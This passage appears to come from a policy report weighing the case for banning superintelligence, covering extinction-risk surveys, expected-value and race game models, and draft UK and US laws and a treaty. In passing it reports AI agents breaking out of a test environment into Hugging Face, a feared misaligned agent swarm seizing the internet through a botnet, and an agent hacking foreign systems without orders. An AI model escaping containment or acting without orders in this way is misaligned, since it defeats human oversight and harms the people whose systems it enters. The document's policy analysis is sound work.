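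Hinton's estimate is listed as 10–20%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50%. Hinton has said that his own judgement is above 50% and that he quotes a lower number because other experts disagree. The lower number already takes their opinions into account, so averaging it with their estimates counts those opinions twice.

More recent warnings come from current and former employees of the leading companies. The first three figures below appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) also reports the Anthropic figure. The researcher gave it after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. The last figure is from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

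| Person | Estimate | Outcome and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no date attached |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |

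Williams's 70% estimate assumes that governments do not intervene. If he thought there was a 50% chance that they would, his overall estimate would be 35%, plus an amount for any danger that remained after they intervened. Headlines tend to omit such conditions. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That is alarming, but it contains no number and does not mention extinction.

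### From a probability to a decision

A probability of catastrophe supports a particular measure only when combined with other numbers. Let p be the chance of catastrophe over the next ten years, r the share of that risk the measure removes, and L the size of the loss. The measure's expected benefit is p × r × L.

Suppose a country of 70 million people counts only its own citizens' lives and values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use to assess road safety. Losing everyone would then cost £140 trillion. Suppose also that the measure costs £10 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk.

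| Risk over ten years | Expected benefit per year | Compared with the £10 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £140 billion | 14 times as large |
| 1% | £14 billion | 1.4 times as large |
| 0.01% | £140 million | About one-seventieth |

The measure breaks even at a risk of about 0.7% over ten years, and researchers' estimates fall on both sides of that figure. When Grace and colleagues asked about the next 100 years, the median answer was 5%, or about 0.5% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. At that level the annual benefit is £7 billion and the measure fails. The mean answer was 14.4%, or about 1.4% a decade, at which the annual benefit is £20 billion and the measure passes. A minister could therefore approve or reject it depending on which average she uses. But if she expects superintelligence within ten years, most of the century's risk may fall in this decade, in which case the measure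 passes on either average.

Once p is well above the break-even point, the decision depends mainly on r. Some measures could make r negative, for instance by moving the work to a country with weaker safeguards. A measure that increased a 10% risk by a tenth would do £140 billion of expected harm a year, and that harm grows with the probability of catastrophe. The Delphi study offers a little evidence on r. Its experts thought pragmatic precautions would reduce the risk from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to somewhere above 10%, removing at most about half of it. They did not assess a ban, and nobody has comparable figures for one.

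Researchers can also end up treating survey answers as facts when they build models. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they defend the number by citing surveys with medians around 5% and the large share of researchers who answered 10% or more. In a simplified version with a single state that is sure to win, racing is the better choice as long as 0.85 is greater than 0.15 × C, where C is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe victory would be. The state should stop once C exceeds 5.7. With a 5% risk, it should stop only once C exceeds 19. Anyone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than losing a race will stop in both cases, so C determines the result, and surveys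 of computer scientists can't provide it because it is a value judgement.

### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Estimates of it therefore rest on personal judgement, which deserves trust when the person has a record of being right about similar questions, and nobody has such a record here. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates.

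Waiting for forecasters to build up a track record won't help much. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction over the next decade at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a minister considers them equally credible. If humanity survives the decade, she should then favour the second forecaster, but only by 53% to 47%.

Forecasters with good records on other subjects also disagree with the specialists. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which subject experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, while "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually well, put it at about 0.4%. But the superforecasters' skill may not transfer to AI, since the professional forecasters whom Steinhardt commissioned badly underestimated its progress in mathematics.

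Estimates also depend on how people express them. AI Impacts describes an experiment where college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who had answered in the ordinary way. But AI Impacts says that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who have not.

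AI models cannot settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than researchers do, but they were trained on much of the same text, which may well include reports of the survey.

AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that a minister who leaves AI development alone is also betting on a probability, just without stating it. It adds that the surveys refute the once-common belief that nobody who works on AI is worried. This seems right. The answers show that a large share of the field will not rule out catastrophe, which is a good reason to investigate and prepare, but they are not precise enough for the calculation above, where the difference between 0.5%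 and 1.4% reversed the verdict.

Governments prepare for threats they cannot quantify. They maintain armies, for example, without calculating the chance of invasion. But invasions have happened many times, so officials know roughly what works against them.

Another difficulty is that eminent experts disagree. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the 2023 statement. The award therefore cannot tell a legislator which of the three to believe. Advocates reply that disagreement is itself a reason for caution, and averaging the estimates partly supports them. If Bengio says 20% and LeCun says 0.01%, a legislator who weights each estimate by her confidence in it must be more than 95% confident in LeCun's to end up below 1%. But averaging also gives whoever chooses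 the panel great influence over the result. One member who is certain of doom and nine who see no risk produce an average of 10%.

Some critics worry that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. In the example above, a 0.01% risk did not justify spending £10 billion a year. If the government also counts future generations and so treats the loss as a thousand times larger, the measure is worth 14 times its cost. With enough future people, a one-in-a-trillion chance would justify the spending. An equally small chance would also justify the opposite policy, since someone can always suggest that superintelligence might save humanity from some other disaster.

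Scher and colleagues answer that 10% is not tiny, and that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Their reply depends on the probability estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. If 10% is roughly right, the objection fails because the case for acting holds even when only people alive today are counted, but the objection is strong if the defensible figure is closer to 0.01%.

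### What a precautionary rule would require

A precautionary rule is meant to let policymakers act without a reliable probability. Governments adopted the mild version in the Rio Declaration at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, the rule would rule out unsettled science as an excuse for delay, and it fits testing, incident reporting and emergency powers well. It doesn't by itself justify a ban, because somebody would still have to show that the ban is cost-effective.

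A stricter version places the burden of proof on the developer. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security Council, said in support of the 2025 statement that until developers "know" that such a technology "cannot escape human control, it must not be unleashed". Like the safety proof that Russell proposes, this rule would for now amount to a prohibition, but it would not require anyone to estimate p.

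But a ban also carries risks. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. If Britain's economy grew half a percentage point more slowly for ten years, it would end up about 5% smaller than it otherwise would have been, a loss of some £150 billion a year. Nobody can prove that a ban would avoid such harm, so the strict rule, applied consistently, would forbid the ban too.

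Medicine is the hardest case for delay. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, and would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many lives. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the required reduction is 0.37 points. ControlAI answers that specialised AI can advance science and medicine without superintelligence. That reduces the loss under a narrow prohibition, but less so under MIRI's limits, which also restrict AI well below superintelligence.

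Delay has the advantage that a government can lift a ban but cannot undo a permanent loss of control. Most of the benefits would still arrive after the ban ended, but too late for people who had died waiting for a treatment. This argument holds only if later governments could lift the ban, and only if the ban stops the work instead of moving it to a rival country or a less careful company.

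## The premise that competition prevents companies and states from stopping alone

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The signers included chief scientists and company founders, and critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop itself (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026).

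Advocates answer with premise 4: a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and somebody still builds the dangerous system. Each company might therefore prefer that everyone stop, yet carry on because it expects the others to. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and fishing is a standard example. A crew that stays in harbour to let the stock recover leaves more fish for the other crews, so they all keep fishing until the stock collapses.

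Governments can prevent overfishing with quotas that bind every boat, and they can set binding limits on AI companies too. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. But no government can impose limits on both the United States and China, so rival states are a much harder case than rival companies in one country.

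### Evidence from inside the industry

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the problem in two essays. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and gave two reasons for slowing down now. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The other was his alarm at the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

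Amodei's plan has three steps, each requiring more cooperation than the last. Anthropic would first act alone, giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He notes that some of these agreements need government support to be legal, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

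Parekh reports that by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly said yes. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had spoken against slowing down. The quick agreement fits the premise, because companies trapped in a race they dislike should welcome a proposal to slow everybody. But it is weak evidence, since they gave up nothing by saying yes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

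*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him announcing that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

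The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated that Anthropic's delay of one training run would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, much less than the length of the delay itself. The estimate is so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

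Amodei's other proposal would slow that research directly by having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on when superintelligence arrives using the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's.

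| Measure | What it would postpone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

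A wait before each new model does more than a single delay because it recurs. Its effect is still fairly small, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra disprove the strongest version of premise 4, that no company will hold back while others carry on. But competition seems to prevent companies from holding back for long enough to matter. The critics of the July letter overlooked that the companies could stop, but that each can gain only a little time by stopping alone.

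### A game between two states

The argument is harder to test for states, because neither the United States nor China has tried stopping. But in the full model by Roussel and colleagues, two states compete and either may win. The model shows when each would do better to stop. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but anyone can check the model's calculations.

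Each state chooses to race or to pause. A pausing state can still build superintelligence first, but it works more slowly and with maximum safety. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the laggard, which is 0 when they are level.
- W, the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If W is 0, the loser benefits as much as the winner.
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states suffer whoever built it. The value of a safe victory counts as 1.
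- σ, uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a modest advantage in speed almost guarantees victory.
- s, the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that paused and 0.85 for one that raced.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance from P to P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ. For two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races while the other pauses wins 81.8% of the time.

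A state that races and wins has an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of losing C. If it races while its rival pauses, its expected payoff is therefore 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, so its expected payoff is 0.5. The table shows one state's payoffs, calculated the same way, at three values of C.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
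|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Do the same as the rival |
| 12 | 0.50 | −0.78 | −1.29 | −1.38 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At C = 1 the states are in the same trap as the fishing crews. Both race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. At C = 4 each state wants to pause only if the other does, so they need to trust each other. At C = 12 a state should pause even if its rival won't.

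The exact thresholds for C come from comparing the expected prize a state gives up by pausing with the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If the rival pauses, pausing gives up 0.195 of expected prize and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 12.3% to zero, so it is worthwhile once C exceeds 0.195/0.123, or about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing gives up 0.243 and cuts the chance only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win anyway, so C must exceed about 8.9.

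Governments act on the harm they perceive, even if the true harm is different. Suppose the true harm is 12, but Washington believes it is 4 and Beijing believes it is 1. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, so Washington does best by racing too. One unpersuaded government is enough to keep both racing, unless the other is so alarmed that it will stop alone. A campaign that convinces only Western legislators may therefore do little to weaken premise 4, even if it is right about the danger.

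The thresholds also depend on how much the loser loses. If the losing state would still enjoy 30% of the benefits (W = 0.7), the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. They also change when one state has a lead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it should pause alone once C exceeds about 1.4, since it will probably win without taking risks. The laggard should race against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. On these assumptions, a country that is well ahead has less reason to race than its hawks think, though nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a value of Δ.

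The game may overstate the benefit of pausing, because it assumes that a state that pauses first can then build superintelligence with no risk. If the control problem is still unsolved when the pause ends, the pause has only delayed the danger. The states also choose only once, so the game can't show what happens when one of them cheats and the other finds out.

### When a larger catastrophe makes no difference

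Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that fear of catastrophe will not slow the race however bad the catastrophe is. In this model the player that deploys first takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system stays under control, D the cost of ruin to each player and I the cost of the investment. The payoffs are:

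- Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Going second: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the same ruin as the leader, so D cancels out when their payoffs are compared, and going first is better whenever πV is greater than I. For example, suppose π is 0.85, V is 10 and I is 1. If D is 100, the payoff is −7.5 for going first and −15 for going second. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −142.5 and −150. Both players expect a loss in each case, but going first is still better by 7.5. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss, and this region grows as D grows.

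Warnings can even speed up the race. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals thinks it can reduce the danger by building superintelligence first, and the worse the potential catastrophe, the more important going first seems. If it gives itself an 85% chance of keeping control and its rival 80%, that difference adds 5 to the value of going first when D is 100 and 50 when D is 1,000. Tan gives Anthropic's strategy as an example. Amodei rejects that description in his November essay, saying that Anthropic aims to show that responsible practices are possible so that competitors adopt them.

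The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the rival is certain to deploy, so a player that waits faces the same danger as one that doesn't. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses alone still has some chance of winning safely, so pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. If it stayed at 15%, no value of C would justify pausing alone, which is Tan's result. Tan therefore shows how dangerous a race is once nobody believes the other side will stop. Tan's model assumes from the start that there is no agreement, so it can't show that states will fail to reach one.

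Tan's remedies all change the payoffs. A developer could post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys a system without independent safety certification. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, which nobody could pay, but a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the winner could promise to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize for the winner's incentives to match the interests of both players.

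Monitoring can reduce the pressure to race while all sides are far from building superintelligence, because each side can see that the other is not about to succeed. Near the end, it may increase that pressure, because a state that sees its rival close to success may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the benefits.

### The objection that restraint hands the lead to China

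A common argument in Washington against restraint is that China would not reciprocate. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that shortly after the 2025 call for a prohibition, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct".

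Opponents who raise this objection agree with premise 4, that nobody will stop alone, but draw a different conclusion from it. Campaigners conclude that governments need a treaty, while these opponents conclude that America should make sure it wins. A legislator can therefore accept that competition prevents restraint without accepting the rest of the campaigners' case.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also said that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely and that people should call it "super intelligence". The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super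 intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) adds that he compared the safety warnings to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses.

That comparison may matter more than the rivalry with China. In the game, a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated assigns C a low value and races even if its rival offers to pause, so reassurance about Chinese intentions would not change its decision.

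China's official position is more favourable to international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But general support for cooperation commits China to little, and it doesn't show that Beijing would let foreigners inspect its data centres. When Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown in September, Parekh summarised the official response as "Washington and Beijing pass".

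Advocates often reply that no country would win a race to uncontrolled superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race between the superpowers: America could lose, the race could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of what they build. Anyone who takes the third danger seriously can't consider it safe for their own side to win.

The reply is correct if premises 2 and 3 are. Knowing that nobody would win gives a government a reason to want a mutual halt, but not much reason to halt alone. Both models already assume that a catastrophe hits winner and loser alike, and states in them often race anyway. Each government may also trust its own engineers to keep control where its rival's would fail.

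A conditional pause deals with this problem more directly. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic has described a pause in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. The United States and China would both have to take part. When C lies between the two thresholds, a state should offer a conditional pause, because it can resume if the other side refuses.

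The main difficulty is cheating. If a secret programme ran for nine months before anyone noticed, it could wipe out most or all of an American lead of 6 to 12 months. Verification has to detect cheating in much less time than that, which is why so much of the argument over treaties concerns how to monitor chips.

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about who should move first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. By Amodei's figures, a three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of America's lead. That loss would be real but limited, and it might be worth accepting if the pause greatly improved the chance of a deal.

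Amodei would keep developing AI, at a controlled pace, while maintaining restrictions on chip exports to China. But the extra year or two he hopes for is longer than the American lead, so the US would fall behind unless China also slowed down, by agreement or otherwise. Lifland, who thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, complains that the November essay hardly discusses international coordination.

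An American slowdown might also slow China somewhat. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American models that Chinese companies exploit would be less capable. A developer can improve its model by training it on the output of a stronger one, so companies that are behind depend partly on the leader's progress. This weakens the China objection, but only while Chinese companies are behind. An American slowdown would give them no reason to stop once they had caught up.

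### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states rely on deterrence instead of trust, with each threatening to sabotage any rival project that seeks a decisive advantage in AI. A state would begin with spying, go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs, and as a last resort bomb the rival's data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They also propose that states strengthen domestic industry and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

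If the threat worked, it would change the payoffs even if neither state feared superintelligence. If sabotage cancelled all the speed a state gained by racing, racing against a pausing rival would be worth 0.425 − 0.075C, less than the 0.5 from pausing even if C is zero.

This only happens if the threat is credible, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would be. Cyberattacks might not stop a well-defended project. Bombing could, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. Officials who think superintelligence is science fiction will not risk war to prevent it.

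Critics disagree about whether the plan can be repaired. David Abecassis of MIRI, who also worked on its draft treaty, has set out changes he thinks the plan needs to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, the launch of missiles, but progress towards superintelligence might consist of thousands of small improvements inside a data centre, so a state could strike too late or hit an ordinary commercial project by mistake.

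The plan could also become more dangerous as governments take superintelligence more seriously. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which adds to the danger of a war there. If deterrence can work, it will probably need agreed limits and reliable information about what each side is doing, which are also the main things a treaty would need.

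### What governments have agreed

The United States and China continued to cooperate after Trump's speech. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the two governments to use talks planned for September to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of AI development, but warned against expecting a treaty. Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit that same month. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the resulting hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, and the encouragement of further cooperation.

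A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, for instance if an American AI agent broke into Chinese systems without orders, but it wouldn't slow AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If AI diplomacy took as long, the first limits would come in about 2035.

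The White House has shown more interest in domestic measures than Trump's speech suggests. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Evaluators with that kind of access could later help verify an international agreement, though China would have to accept something comparable.

On 9 November six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the two leading countries can spread good practice, but it can't solve the problem, which is mainly that those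 two countries fear each other.

Hours before Trump spoke in September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on the leading countries to share information about new safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November he asked countries to develop one within a year, backed by independent oversight. Even if they meet that deadline, the framework will need the support of Trump, who has rejected international control.

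## The laws and treaties proposed, and whether they follow from the risk

Campaigners and legislators have turned the demand to stop superintelligence into three detailed texts: a British bill, an American bill and a draft treaty. A law has to be more exact than a petition, because engineers need to know which work could send them to prison. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, a government can't wait until somebody has built it to enforce a ban, so all three texts have to restrict earlier work. Nobody knows how early those restrictions need to start.

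### The British bill

ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents it as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in its draft of May 2026, defines superintelligence by the harm a system can do, without mentioning intelligence. A system qualifies if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost identical wording from Sobel's version and describes the same main components: controls on precursors, new criminal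 offences and a duty to seek a treaty. ControlAI's draft therefore seems to have reached Parliament largely intact, though some details needed correcting. For example, one section sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection contains only a duty on the minister, and the offence is in section 13(9).

Most of the bill concerns precursors, the things it regulates because they may lead to superintelligence:

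- A precursor resource is a measurable input that developers of superintelligence would need. The Home Secretary must list computing power and may add others.
- A precursor skill is an ability whose growth suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The bill names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.
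- A precursor accelerant is a research aim that would make superintelligence much easier or likelier to build. The bill names one, automating AI research.

The bill sets no limit on computing power, but it would require major suppliers to record who uses it and report their capacity to the government. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models materially better at a precursor skill, such as filtering the training data. Automating AI research would be a crime in itself.

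Anyone who develops, deploys or operates a superintelligence, or who intentionally works on an accelerant, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would confiscate the model, code and hardware and normally order their destruction.

A developer who isn't aiming at superintelligence could still be guilty through recklessness. If the work has materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume a substantial risk that it could lead to superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead, and a relevant breach of the prescribed precautions would normally prove that.

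Some of the enforcement powers are well suited to the problems with testing. Inspectors could test a company's model without letting the company watch or keep the detailed results, so neither the company nor its next model could learn what the test contains. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no rule, on a reasonable belief that a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level. This power makes sense because nobody can predict what abilities the technology will have.

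### The American bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and changed its definition of superintelligence before releasing the text on 23 September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The released text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Because it included the word "match", the early wording would also have banned AGI.

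A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Like the British definition, this second part is based on what a system could do to people, regardless of how clever it is.

Sanders and Casar's bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a term Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death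 penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

The pause ends when an administrative condition is met, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. An efficient department could end it within a year even if researchers had made no progress on control. The pause gives officials time to write rules, and the bill's permanent ban is meant to prevent superintelligence.

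The department's duties would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. If premise 2 is right, this might be impossible, because the system would by definition be beyond its developers' control. The ban can therefore protect people only if officials enforce it before anyone finishes building such a system.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would regulate chips, training runs and research, which all exist already, so nobody would have to recognise a superintelligence to apply it. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

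To enforce these limits, the signatories would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and move large groups of them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 H100s provide. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of this checking.

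The chip limit and the training limits fit together well. In ordinary use, an H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 training operations a second. At that speed, 16 H100s would reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 operations in about two weeks but need four years to reach the prohibited one. A group of chips small enough to avoid inspection is therefore too slow to do much harm by itself.

Because better algorithms can improve models without more computing power, the agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, perhaps for decades. Countries that refused to cooperate could face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of their AI projects,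 a threat similar to the one in the deterrence plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors.

### Narrower measures

Several proposals try to make AI failures less dangerous, on the assumption that people will continue to develop more capable systems. In Britain, Sobel proposed one as new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it would let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. The clause defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Sobel also sponsored, and ControlAI also promoted, another measure that would define the word differently.

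The American AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require frontier AI companies to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Acting on a specific model is more precise than cutting off a whole data centre, which may also be running hospital records or payment systems. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

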